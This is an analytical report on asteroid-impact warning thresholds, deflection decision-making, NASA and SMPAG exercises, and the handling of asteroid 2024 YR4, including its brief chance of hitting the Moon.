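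ESA updates its warnings more often as the possible impact date approaches. Until three months before that date, it issues updates whenever it has new information. It then updates at least every 24 hours in the last three months, every 12 hours in the last month and every three hours in the last two weeks. ESA also considers issuing a milder notice, called an information release, for objects with more than a 1% chance of hitting another body, such as the Moon.

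The plan commits ESA to staying in line with IAWN and SMPAG. Detlef Koschny, who signed it in 2016, was representing ESA as SMPAG's chair in February 2025. The two roles are separate, because the plan governs what ESA tells its own member states, while IAWN informs the SMPAG chair and the other members when an asteroid meets the third criterion.

None of these thresholds appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. IAWN's steering committee applied the 1% and 10% figures in February 2025, during its first official warning. It also decided to send an all-clear if the probability fell below 1%, and another notice if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. The committee was still discussing when to call for extra observations of less threatening asteroids.

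In August 2026, NASA's *National Policy and Planning* page still listed the 2021 protocols and the 2023 strategy, with no replacement for either. Directive 8740.1 is due to expire on 27 January 2027, according to NASA's list of directives, and renewing it would be a good opportunity to add the 1% threshold that NASA already uses.

### Population, cost and expected deaths

The 2017 criteria don't depend on how many people live under the risk corridor, so a corridor mostly over ocean triggers the same steps at the same probability as one that crosses several large cities. An area the size of the one flattened at Tunguska would hold about 32,000 people at Earth's average population density, counting the oceans. It would hold 10 million in a metropolitan area with 5,000 people per square kilometer.

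IAWN could also publish expected deaths, meaning deaths multiplied by the probability of impact, with its first warning or soon after. NASA has a model that simulates millions of possible impacts by a given asteroid and estimates how many people the blast, heat, tsunamis or effects on the climate would harm. According to the 2021 protocols, an assessment takes half a day to three days.

Using expected deaths as the threshold itself is harder to defend. The estimates depend on the asteroid's density and strength, which are often unknown, so governments could lose time arguing over them, whereas anyone can check the present criteria against published figures. Sparsely populated countries might also object, because they would get a later warning than densely populated countries facing the same chance of a direct hit.

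A simple rule could still account for size. The area damaged by a blast grows roughly with the square of the asteroid's width, so a 300-meter asteroid damages about 36 times the area that a 50-meter one does. If people were spread evenly, the expected deaths from a 0.028% chance of the larger impact would equal those from a 1% chance of the smaller one. Under such a rule, SMPAG would have begun planning for the invented 300-meter asteroid long before its impact probability reached 0.8%. At the background rate for asteroids of that size, such alarms would come at most once every 15 to 19 years on average.

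The criteria also leave out the cost of responding. This matters little at the planning stage, because meetings and design studies are cheap, but it matters more once agencies have to pay for a spacecraft. The American benchmarks include cost, but they compare it with the damage an impact would do, without multiplying that damage by the probability of impact. A $400 million mission to prevent a 10% chance of $500 million in damage would pass the test, although the expected loss is only $50 million. To break even at that probability, the mission would have to prevent $4 billion in damage.

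The benchmark of 100 deaths also assumes that the impact happens, so at a 10% impact probability it corresponds to about ten expected deaths. It counts only people whom an evacuation could not save. Leaving out people who could be evacuated makes sense for a small asteroid with a short corridor, but evacuating every city along a corridor that crosses a continent may be impossible, so the council counts deaths in areas too large to evacuate.

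## Deciding to deflect before an impact is certain

SMPAG starts planning missions at a 1% chance of impact, but no international rule sets the probability at which governments should launch one. A National Academies report called starting mitigation "a sociopolitical decision, not a technical decision", which depends partly on how likely people think an impact must be before mitigation is required. Rusty Schweickart wanted governments to set that threshold in advance, because they will often have to decide before anyone knows whether the asteroid will hit.

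### Schweickart's argument for acting early

After his exchange with NASA over Apophis, Schweickart chaired a committee of the Association of Space Explorers, an organization of astronauts and cosmonauts. Over two years, the committee and a panel of scientists, lawyers, diplomats and disaster experts wrote *Asteroid Threats: A Call for Global Response*. Schweickart (2008) sets out the reasoning in *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation*.

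Schweickart estimated that governments would have to decide 10 to 15 years before the impact date to allow time to build the spacecraft, reach the asteroid and let the push take effect. The impact probability may still be well below 100% then. *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together* explains that the mission would have to launch before anyone was absolutely sure that the asteroid would hit. Most missions launched at low probabilities would turn out to have been unnecessary, but governments that waited for certainty might have only evacuation left.

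Schweickart expected that within 15 years astronomers would know of more than 500,000 near-Earth asteroids, and that dozens would look threatening enough to need a decision about deflection. Discoveries have come much more slowly, and the total was still below 45,000 in October 2025, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

The 2008 report proposed one body to issue warnings, another to plan missions, and an intergovernmental group to set the thresholds for launching a deflection and make recommendations to the UN Security Council. IAWN and SMPAG now do the first two jobs, but nobody has set up the intergovernmental group.

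### What a 10% launch rule would mean

Suppose governments agreed to launch a deflection mission whenever an asteroid's impact probability reached 10%. If every launch came at exactly 10%, nine missions in ten would, on average, target an asteroid that was going to miss Earth. The chance that the first ten missions would all be unnecessary is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Launches would be rare, however. Asteroids at least 50 meters wide hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, or 0.02 times per century on average. Dividing that rate by the threshold gives the largest number of launches to expect per century.

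| Launch threshold | Unnecessary missions | Launches per century, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 9 in 10 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 99 in 100 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 999 in 1,000 | 20 |

If Schweickart's dozens of cases were all at least 50 meters wide, most would have impact probabilities of around 0.1% or less, too low to trigger a launch under a 10% rule. The rarity of launches also creates a political problem, because a government that followed the rule would probably launch one mission at most, and there would be a 90% chance that it looked like a waste of money.

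The rule also needs a condition about when to push. At a 10% impact probability, the strip of possible positions is about ten Earth diameters long. If Earth lies in the middle, pushing the asteroid by one Earth diameter moves some possible orbits off Earth and others onto it, so the probability stays at 10%. Without better data, engineers would have to move the asteroid by about five and a half Earth diameters to be sure of a miss.

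So it can make sense to launch an interceptor when the impact probability is 10%, but usually not to hit the asteroid until a reconnaissance spacecraft has measured its orbit. If the asteroid turns out to be harmless, the interceptor can fly past it.

### NASA's 2024 exercise: a 72% chance of impact

NASA and FEMA tested American decision-making on 2 and 3 April 2024, with about 95 participants from US agencies, ESA, the United Nations and elsewhere. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes what the participants were told and how they responded.

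The invented asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038, a little over 14 years away. It was probably 100 to 320 meters wide, but could have been anywhere from 60 to 800. The risk corridor ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Mediterranean to Saudi Arabia. An impact would affect 270,000 people on average, but the number could be anywhere from zero to 20 million. Preventing it might take anywhere from one to twelve kinetic impactors, which are spacecraft that ram the asteroid. The asteroid had moved too close to the Sun in the sky for telescopes to see it for the next seven months.

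After the first day's discussion, a small group drew up three courses of action for senior officials:

- wait for new observations in November 2024
- start work at once on a flyby spacecraft, costing $200 million to $400 million, which could reach the asteroid in July 2027
- start work on a spacecraft that would stay with the asteroid, costing $800 million to $1 billion, with the option of adding equipment to deflect it for another $200 million to $300 million

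No one opposed reconnaissance, and NASA's senior officials supported both missions. But senior officials said Congress was unlikely to pay for a mission until the impact probability reached 100%. One participant wrote that "Congress will tell us to wait". Without new funding, NASA could pay for early studies only by taking money from other projects. Its officials said that in the meantime they would prepare designs and look for spacecraft already in flight, such as Lucy, that could visit the asteroid.

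The asteroid in the exercise far exceeded the American benchmarks for considering reconnaissance and deflection, but those benchmarks don't provide money or determine which mission to choose. The exercise shows only how officials expect Congress to act, and Congress might act differently if the asteroid were real. Still, officials' expectations could delay a request for funds.

Waiting until November would have been defensible. It would probably have delayed the flyby by about a year, to July 2028. Waiting for certainty would have been much harder to justify, since one specialist warned that even the November observations might not settle whether the asteroid would hit. At a 72% chance of impact, the expected number of people affected was already about 194,000. NASA recommended working out the latest approval date for each mission and how much money it would need at each stage.

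### The 2025 exercise: design first, build later

SMPAG played the first part of another exercise in real time, for presentation at the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference in South Africa. On 1 August 2024 its members learned that an invented asteroid, 2024 PDC25, had a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth on 24 April 2041. It was most likely 90 to 160 meters wide.

NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise Panel 1a* (2025) gives an 88% chance that the impact probability would be below 1% by mid-December, a 5% chance that it would be between 1% and 10%, and a 7% chance that it would be higher. If the middle group averaged 4% and the lowest nearly zero, the highest group had to average about 20% to make the overall average 1.6%. About four in five missions in that group would be unnecessary. A rule of deflecting at 10% can therefore lead to fewer than nine unnecessary missions in ten, because new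 data often raise the probability well above the threshold.

By early October the probability of impact had reached 10%. Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025) report in *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* that SMPAG recommended starting to design reconnaissance and deflection missions as soon as possible. It also suggested redirecting a spacecraft already in flight and simulating attempts to break up the asteroid. Design costs much less than construction, so governments could start designing at 10% and decide whether to build once telescope observations in August 2025 had shown whether the asteroid would hit.

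The impact then became certain in the scenario. Construction of the flyby spacecraft began in October 2025, and the spacecraft passed the asteroid in April 2028. The exercise avoided Schweickart's hardest case, since certainty came more than 15 years before impact. If the asteroid had disappeared from view for several years, governments would have had to decide whether to pay for construction while the probability of impact was still 10% or 18%.

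The second part of the exercise began after the flyby. NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise Panel 1b* (2025) puts the asteroid's width at about 150 meters and its impact point somewhere along a 470-kilometer corridor in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An impact would affect about 500,000 people on average. A deflection mission could push the asteroid in either of two directions.

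| | Northward | Southward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to miss Earth | 7,370 km | 15,352 km |
| People living along the path | 80 to 120 million | 15 to 25 million |
| Kinetic impactors | Cannot push this way | 4 to 7, plus a spacecraft to observe |
| Ion beam spacecraft | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Nuclear option | One spacecraft with several devices | One spacecraft with several devices |

An ion beam spacecraft would push the asteroid slowly by firing its engines at it for months or years. Two of them would be enough for a partial deflection that moved the impact south to the Southern Ocean. A simulation found that the waves would be too small to cause substantial damage, but the effect of an impact on or near the Antarctic ice sheet was uncertain.

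SMPAG recommended that governments choose a direction for the deflection, then decide whether a partial deflection was acceptable, and then choose a method. SMPAG could only advise, so it left the most contentious choices to a process that NASA had found unclear the year before.

### Dangers that a deflection could create

If a deflection stops early, the asteroid may still hit Earth, but somewhere else along the corridor. Schweickart regarded this as unavoidable, because the predicted impact point has to cross part of Earth's surface before it moves off the edge. A campaign against 2024 PDC25 with a 90% chance of complete success would cut the chance of impact from 100% to 10%, but much of the remaining risk would fall on people who had been in no danger before.

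Countries along the corridor might therefore disagree about which way to push. One participant in the 2024 exercise asked how the United States would feel if a hostile country in the corridor decided on its own to send a nuclear device. Another worried that a country able to help might hold back for fear of liability if it failed.

The Outer Space Institute's draft of an ideal response includes backup spacecraft to reduce the danger of a partial deflection. It also includes an agreement made before astronomers detect any threat, which would reduce the danger of a dispute. Governments will find it easier to agree on a rule for choosing the direction of deflection while none of them knows who will be in the impact corridor.

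A successful push could also send the asteroid through a keyhole and bring it back years later. To prevent this, Schweickart proposed following the main push with a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers nearby and slowly tows the asteroid with its own gravity. The danger is also small. If keyholes were as narrow and as far apart as the 2036 keyhole for Apophis and its neighbors, an asteroid pushed to a random point would have at most about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing through one.

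Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro raised a different objection in 1994, arguing that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it, and that the risk of misuse might exceed the natural risk. An attacker would have far more asteroids to choose from than a defender would need to stop. For every asteroid that hits Earth at 15 kilometers a second, about 2,300 pass closer than the Moon.

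Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that, in the near term, asteroids would make poor weapons. They are indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once, and even people who wanted to kill almost everyone would have cheaper means. It also argues that being able to deflect an asteroid doesn't necessarily mean being able to aim one, because an attacker has to bring it to a particular place, while a defender only has to make it miss. Moving an asteroid from the Moon's distance onto Earth would mean shifting it about 380,000 kilometers, at least 25 times as far as either deflection of 2024 PDC25.

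These replies are convincing for most asteroids but weaker for one about to pass close to a keyhole, where a tiny push could put it on course to hit Earth later. Even then, astronomers would probably notice the new orbit years before the impact, giving other countries time to respond. Sagan and Ostro's argument is a good reason to put deflection missions under international scrutiny, but it seems too weak to justify letting an asteroid hit Earth.

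Nuclear devices cause more immediate concern. State Department participants in the 2024 exercise said that the United States had treaty obligations covering the use of nuclear devices in space and should consider such devices only as a last resort. Schweickart estimated that kinetic impactors and gravity tractors could handle about 98% of the threat, and that an impact that only a nuclear device could prevent comes about once in 100,000 years.

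### DART and readiness in 2026

In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimeters a second. Material thrown off the surface added to the push. DART showed that a spacecraft can find and hit an asteroid of this size and measurably change its motion, but not how an asteroid with a different structure would respond. Nobody has repeated the test. Kinetic impact, the method DART used, is the only deflection method that NASA has counted as demonstrated in flight.

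Moving the invented asteroid 2024 PDC25 by 15,352 kilometers in eight and a half years would take a speed change of roughly 19 millimeters a second, by the formula Chesley used for Apophis. That is about seven times the change DART made to Dimorphos, which was about the same size. A single, much harder blow might break the asteroid apart. Cano and colleagues limited each hit to a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, or about 8 millimeters a second, so even ideal impactors would have to hit at least three times.

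DART cost $325 million. Four to seven similar spacecraft, plus one to stay with the asteroid and observe it, would cost roughly $2 billion to $3 billion. At a 10% chance of impact, such a campaign would pay for itself if it could prevent $20 billion to $30 billion in damage.

Governments could not launch such a campaign quickly. The 2024 exercise allowed three years to build a flyby spacecraft and five to build one that stays with the asteroid. Participants were willing to cut a year from those schedules but considered cutting two years too risky. Nuth, Barbee and Leung estimate that an interceptor takes about five years to design, build, test and launch. They propose building one in advance and storing it. As of 2026, no space agency appears to have one in storage.

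Redirecting a spacecraft would be faster, but it depends on which spacecraft are already in space. ESA's representative at the 2024 exercise offered the Gaia space telescope, which ESA switched off in March 2025. In October 2025, SMPAG was still reviewing a draft on the consequences of failed missions, and it had not finished its study of the nuclear option or its criteria for choosing where to move an asteroid. Its next joint exercise is due in May 2027.

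## Asteroid 2024 YR4: the first official warning

On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its first official warning, about asteroid 2024 YR4. The asteroid, then thought to be 40 to 90 meters wide, had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was down to 0.004% by 24 February. A possible Moon impact remained a smaller worry until early 2026.

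NASA's review of May 2025 is the fullest account of how officials handled the case. Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, wrote it after interviewing 36 specialists and reading some 900 emails. The office he was reviewing commissioned the work, so his praise for the office deserves some caution, but his record of dates and decisions is detailed.

### From discovery to a 1% chance

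ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, discovered the asteroid from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at 2.2 times the Moon's distance. Observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia then observed it, and the Minor Planet Center announced it 12 hours after the discovery. Its orbit takes almost exactly four years, so it would return in 2028 and 2032. Sentry, Aegis and NEODyS all calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth in 2032.

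CNEOS raised the asteroid to Torino level 1 on 29 December and alerted NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office two days later. The rating drew little attention because level 1 ratings occur two or three times a year. But astronomers had only until early April to observe the asteroid from the ground. It was fading by about a tenth of a magnitude a day and would then be too faint for any ground-based telescope until mid-2028.

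On 8 January, wildfires forced JPL to close, and its servers went down. Farnocchia, who was calculating the asteroid's orbit for CNEOS, continued working from his home in Idaho while the two European systems kept running.

Astronomers also searched old images for a precovery, which had ended the Apophis alarm in 2004. A Catalina Sky Survey telescope in Arizona had taken images on 2 September 2016, when 2024 YR4 was unusually bright. They covered about 30% of the asteroid's possible positions, including those it would have occupied if it was going to hit Earth in 2032, but nobody could find it in them. The scare over 2004 AS1 had ended when astronomers looked at a patch of sky and found nothing there. But 2024 YR4 would have been barely bright enough to show up in the 2016 images, so Micheli and colleagues could not treat its absence as proof that it would miss.

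New images from the Very Large Telescope in Chile on 21 January raised the impact probability. Soon afterwards CNEOS put it at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The three teams compared which measurements they trusted, and by 27 January they agreed that it had passed 1%. Their estimates had differed by a factor of two less than a week earlier, so a threshold of exactly 1% is less precise than it looks.

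### Simulating how the probability might move

CNEOS also estimated how the impact probability was likely to change. Its software sampled one of the asteroid's possible orbits, treated it as the true one, and simulated the positions that telescopes would measure over the following weeks, with realistic errors. It then recalculated the impact probability with those simulated measurements added. Repeating this for many orbits showed how often the probability rose past a given level.

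Around 12 January, Farnocchia told Kelly Fast, NASA's acting Planetary Defense Officer, that the impact probability had a 70% chance of passing 1%. He expected this to happen between mid-February and mid-March.

The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the rule that a probability of p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching q. A 70% chance of reaching 1% requires a current probability of at least 0.7%. The nearest dated CNEOS figure in Borzych's account is 0.55%, for 21 January, and Farnocchia described the probability as increasing steadily until it crossed 1%. The probability on 12 January was therefore probably 0.55% or less, which would give it at most a 55% chance of reaching 1%.

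So the 70% forecast was probably somewhat too high, unless CNEOS's figure had briefly been higher than it was on 21 January. The limit depends heavily on how analysts weight the observations. At ESA's later figure of 0.99%, a 70% chance would have been well within it. The probability did pass 1%, but that doesn't settle whether the forecast was too high, since passing 1% would have been unsurprising at a 55% chance too.

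The simulations were still useful. On 22 January, six days before she had to send the formal notices, Fast warned the head of NASA's planetary science division that the asteroid might soon reach the reporting threshold. That day, Paul Chodas of CNEOS thought the impact probability might rise to 4% or 5%, and hoped it would then drop to zero. Even starting from 0.99%, the chance of reaching 4% was at most one in four.

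Farnocchia reran the simulations for IAWN's meeting on 4 February, assuming that future measurements would be accurate to 50 milliarcseconds, about 1/36,000 of the Moon's apparent width. He found that the impact probability would most likely drop below 0.1%, but there was a real possibility that it would still be substantial when the asteroid faded from view.

### Who learned of the threat, and when

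Anyone could see the probability on the monitoring centers' web pages from the start. The formal notices took longer.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Recipients | Rule or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | The three monitoring teams | Their practice of checking results above −2 on the Palermo Scale |
| 31 December | Enough for Torino level 1 | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office | CNEOS's alert after the asteroid stayed at level 1 |
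| 22 January 2025 | 0.5% to 0.99% | The head of NASA's planetary science division | Fast's advance notice |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA's leaders, the White House science office, FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department | NASA Policy Directive 8740.1 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Other US agencies, including Space Command and the Geological Survey | The 2023 national strategy |
| 29 January | 1.3% | SMPAG's chair and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs | IAWN's 1% threshold |
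| 30 January | 1.3% | UN member states | The UN office's role of passing on IAWN's warnings |
| 18 February | 3.1% | No new formal notice | IAWN's next trigger was 10% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The recipients of the January warnings | IAWN's decision to send an all-clear below 1% |

The three teams agreed on 27 January that the probability was above 1%. NASA's associate administrator for science approved the American notices the following evening, and Fast sent them at 8:56 and 8:57 p.m. A new administration had taken office on 20 January, so NASA first had to work out whom to notify at some agencies.

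Fast was also IAWN's coordinating officer. She and the steering committee spent much of 29 January agreeing on the wording of the international warning. It went out at 9:23 p.m., and the United Nations sent it to member states the next day.

Three days from agreement to worldwide notification is fast enough when the possible impact is almost eight years away, but it would be too slow for an asteroid discovered a few days before impact. IAWN can now use this warning as a template, which should make future warnings faster to draft.

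### The peak and the fall

The impact probability was 1.6% on 5 February and reached 1.9% soon after. The full Moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and by the time they resumed, the asteroid had faded to magnitude 24, too faint for small telescopes to observe.

The 18 February peak was based on just two new position measurements, one each from telescopes in the Canary Islands and New Mexico. CNEOS calculated an impact probability of 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. That evening a measurement from the Lowell Discovery Telescope in Arizona lowered CNEOS's figure to 2.5%. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the probability, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. Borzych dates the drop below 1% to 20 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) dates it to 21 February.

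IAWN waited three or four days before sending the all-clear, to be sure the impact probability would stay low. By then the probability was 1 in 26,000. Faggioli and colleagues report that the monitoring centers formally excluded a 2032 impact with Earth on 8 March.

Most harmless asteroids never reach an impact probability as high as 2024 YR4's 3.1%, or need as much observation. By the p/q rule, an asteroid that starts at 0.05% has at most a 1 in 62 chance of ever reaching 3.1%. Observers at 63 stations reported 504 positions of 2024 YR4 in less than six months.

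### SMPAG's decision to wait

The warning of 29 January also put the asteroid before SMPAG. The central estimate of its width was just under 60 meters, which met the criterion for planning missions. SMPAG met online on 31 January and concluded, according to its published statement, that it was "too early to take immediate action".

It met again in Vienna on 5 February. The members had begun to discuss possible responses but thought it was too early to recommend specific missions. They planned to reconsider at the end of April or in early May, shortly before the asteroid faded from view, or sooner if the threat grew.

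The main reason was that more data were coming. Borzych explains that if later observations raised the probability, planning could begin "with little lost time". NASA had reached the same view. Borzych adds that the thresholds are non-binding recommendations.

The asteroid's size was also uncertain. Rivkin, MacLennan and colleagues (2025) note in *JWST as a Planetary Defense Asset* that the estimated range of 40 to 90 meters straddled SMPAG's 50-meter minimum. But the uncertainty was a weak reason to wait, because an asteroid of unknown width qualifies if its absolute magnitude is about 26 or brighter, and 2024 YR4 was brighter than that, at about 24. Measurements of its heat by the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) on 26 March put the width at 60 meters, give or take 7, with a 92% chance that it was above 50.

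The expectation that new data would remove the threat also doesn't justify postponing planning by itself. The same expectation holds for nearly every asteroid that reaches 1%, and SMPAG chose that figure knowing that 99 in 100 such alarms would be false. If the expectation were enough, the threshold would almost never have any effect.

Telescopes could follow the asteroid for another two months, and JWST for longer, so SMPAG could expect a much better estimate of the impact probability by a known date. The same 1.6% probability would have justified a different decision if the asteroid had been about to go out of view for three years.

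Waiting until early May would have used up three months of the 7.9 years left before the possible impact. If a spacecraft would otherwise have reached the asteroid four years before that date, a three-month delay would have increased the push needed to deflect it by about 7%. The asteroid also had only a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth, so the expected harm from waiting was small.

Starting to plan missions would also have taken little effort, though. SMPAG's teams had been meeting every week since August 2024 to plan missions against the invented asteroid 2024 PDC25, according to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). In that exercise, they began work at an impact probability of 1.6%, with almost 17 years left. They carried on with the exercise when 2024 YR4, a real asteroid, had the same impact probability and less than half as much time left.

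Some specialists began studies on their own. Brent Barbee of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center looked at reconnaissance and deflection missions, and Japan's space agency examined whether its Hayabusa2 spacecraft could deflect the asteroid. NASA decided not to publicize any such work yet. These informal studies made the delay less risky, but they depended on volunteers.

On the whole, SMPAG's decision was reasonable, mainly because it set a date to revisit it. Borzych says that starting planning at Torino level 1, as exercises traditionally have, proved premature in practice, and he recommends changing the exercises and the guidance accordingly. The later fall in impact probability to zero is poor evidence for his view, since about 97 in 100 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact will miss Earth regardless of what SMPAG does. A more useful change would be to let SMPAG postpone planning only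 when decisive observations are due within a few months.

### If the asteroid had faded from view above 1%

IAWN wrote in its first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), that the impact probability could reach "a couple tens of percent" by April, though it was more likely to drop below 1%. Starting from 1.3%, the chance of the probability reaching 20% was at most 6.5%. An asteroid on course to hit Earth would have been far more likely to reach 20% than one that was going to miss.

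IAWN would then have sent another notice, and SMPAG would have had to decide in April or May whether to start planning. Governments would have faced the choice that Schweickart described in 2008, with an impact probability of perhaps 20% and no way to observe the asteroid from the ground for three years.

They could not have waited for those observations, because by mid-2028 only about four and a half years would have remained before the possible impact. The National Science and Technology Council allows three and a half to six years for building a reconnaissance spacecraft and flying it to its target, so a mission approved then would have arrived in 2032 at the earliest. A mission approved in May 2025 could have arrived between late 2028 and the middle of 2031, but engineers would still have had to start work on the deflection spacecraft before seeing its results.

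Barbee's group at Goddard found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could reach the asteroid in February 2027. Barbee said nobody could currently build one in time for that launch.

A late deflection would have been difficult even for such a small asteroid. The asteroid's approach speed was 13 kilometers a second, at which gravity widens Earth's target disc to a radius of about 8,400 kilometers. By the formula Chesley used for Apophis, moving the asteroid that far in four years takes a speed change of

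8,400 km / (3 × 4 years) = 22 millimeters a second

A 60-meter rock with twice the density of water has an escape velocity of about 32 millimeters a second. SMPAG's exercise limited the change in velocity from each hit to a tenth of the escape velocity. Under that limit, deflecting 2024 YR4 would have taken at least seven kinetic impactors. Governments might have preferred to break the asteroid up, or to evacuate the area once they knew where it would fall.

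ESA asked on 6 February whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. One outside analysis suggested that a single image might cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's 2032 position from 270,000 kilometers to 25,000. Lucy's team was less sure, and CNEOS expected ground telescopes to do as well within a month, so NASA did not pursue the idea.

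JWST was the better option. It photographed the asteroid in February 2026, and a similar observation would have shortened the wait from three years to nine months. But the asteroid was then fainter than any near-Earth object seen before, and in the spring of 2025 nobody could be sure that JWST would detect it.

### The impact corridor

The first warning described the places at risk in words: the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. It said blast damage could extend up to 50 kilometers from the impact point. NASA decided to publish a more specific corridor only if the probability rose further before the asteroid faded from view.

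Its reasoning was that a map of the corridor shows only the asteroid's possible positions that fall on Earth. The impact probability was 1.3%, so nearly all of the possible positions were in empty space. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former Planetary Defense Officer, also thought any corridor would be inaccurate and soon out of date. On 29 January he asked other organizations not to publish their corridor maps online.

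An amateur scientist posted a map of the corridor anyway, using public observations, and it was fairly accurate at the time. A newspaper then redrew it with the line crossing several countries that weren't on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

NASA was right that a bare map misleads, but withholding an official map left newspapers to rely on unofficial ones. IAWN had already named the regions, so an official map would have revealed little more. It could have shown the corridor alongside the whole strip, with Earth as a small dot on the strip, and stated that the asteroid had about a 99% chance of missing. The case for publishing gets stronger as the probability of impact rises, because people along the corridor have more reason to prepare.

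### The missed radar window

Radar measures an asteroid's distance directly, but only when the asteroid is close. It could have ended the alarm over 2024 YR4 before most people heard about the asteroid. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have detected it until about 29 December, the day CNEOS raised it to level 1.

Lance Benner, who leads JPL's radar research, told Borzych that his team would have tried to observe the asteroid if someone had texted them by 28 December. They would probably have detected it and measured its distance to within 1.5 kilometers. That measurement, combined with the other December observations, might have kept the asteroid from reaching level 1. But Goldstone's three radar observers were away for the holidays, and Borzych considers success unlikely with so little time.

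If the Arecibo radar had not collapsed in 2020, it could have observed the asteroid until about 2 January. Farnocchia estimated that within a week of discovery, Arecibo alone would have reduced the uncertainty in the 2032 position to 70,000 kilometers, and Arecibo and Goldstone together would have reduced it to 15,000 kilometers. Telescopes took until May to reduce it to 70,000 kilometers.

Other specialists also heard too late. Astronomers who measure orbits watch Sentry's list, but those who study an asteroid's size and composition generally don't. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed 2024 YR4 until 2 January, and an asteroid specialist was using it that night, unaware of the rating. Andrew Rivkin, who went on to lead the JWST observations, learned from Schweickart on 14 January that the asteroid was important. The ATLAS team, which had discovered the asteroid, found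 out in mid-January. Its members searched their own archive only after that, and found a faint streak from 25 December that improved the orbit.

Borzych recommends automatic alerts whenever an asteroid reaches Torino level 1, along with a standing chat channel for observers. IAWN tried both in April 2025, when 2025 FA22 briefly reached level 1.

Alerts based on CNEOS's rating would still have come too late for Goldstone, but ESA and NEODyS had calculated slightly higher probabilities and rated the asteroid at level 1 from the start. If a level 1 rating from any one of the three systems had been enough to trigger an alert, it could have gone out on 27 December. Level 1 ratings are rare enough that the extra false alarms would add little work for observers.

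The review also found delays in public communication. NASA's web posts needed approval from senior officials, and ESA released some information earlier. CNEOS suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current probability, the Torino level and when the asteroid would be observable. Readers could use the observing dates to judge how soon to expect a better estimate.

### The chance of hitting the Moon

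As the range of the asteroid's possible positions narrowed and moved away from Earth, it still included the Moon. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February 2025. The estimate rose to 3.8% after JWST's observations in March, and to 4.3% after JWST measured the asteroid's position once more on 11 May.

The figure can be checked with the formula for the Apophis keyhole. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, put the asteroid's most likely position 269,000 kilometers along the strip from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometers. It would hit the Moon if it passed between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometers, a gap 2,630 kilometers wide. The middle of the gap was 0.43 standard deviations from the most likely position, so

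P = 2,630 / (23,000 × √(2π)) × e^(−0.43²/2) = 4.2%

which is very close to the official 4.3%.

An impact on the Moon would have released about 6.5 megatons of energy and left a crater about a kilometer across. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls it potentially the most energetic lunar impact ever recorded and estimates that the resulting moonquake would be about magnitude 5.

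The danger to people on Earth was indirect. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) estimated that up to 100,000 tons of lunar rock could escape the Moon's gravity. Depending on the impact point, more than a tenth of it might reach Earth within days, and satellites could then receive years' worth of ordinary meteoroid exposure at once. They put the overall chance of this at about 1%, or roughly one in four if the asteroid did hit the Moon. *Observation Timelines* predicts that only a small fraction of the debris would reach Earth, so the threat to satellites would be uncertain even if a lunar impact were certain.

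A 4.3% chance of impact by a 60-meter asteroid would have required a warning and met the criterion for mission planning if the target had been Earth, but the criteria cover only Earth. Borzych notes that IAWN and NASA's planetary defense office had not been directed to monitor lunar impacts. ESA's information plan allowed it to consider issuing a notice about a lunar impact but did not require one.

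The monitoring centers calculated the lunar probability anyway. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) examined possible missions, including one to deflect the asteroid away from the Moon. Ground-based telescopes would not see the asteroid again until 2028, which is too late to prepare such a mission, according to *2024 YR4*, a 2026 search for images of the asteroid taken before its discovery.

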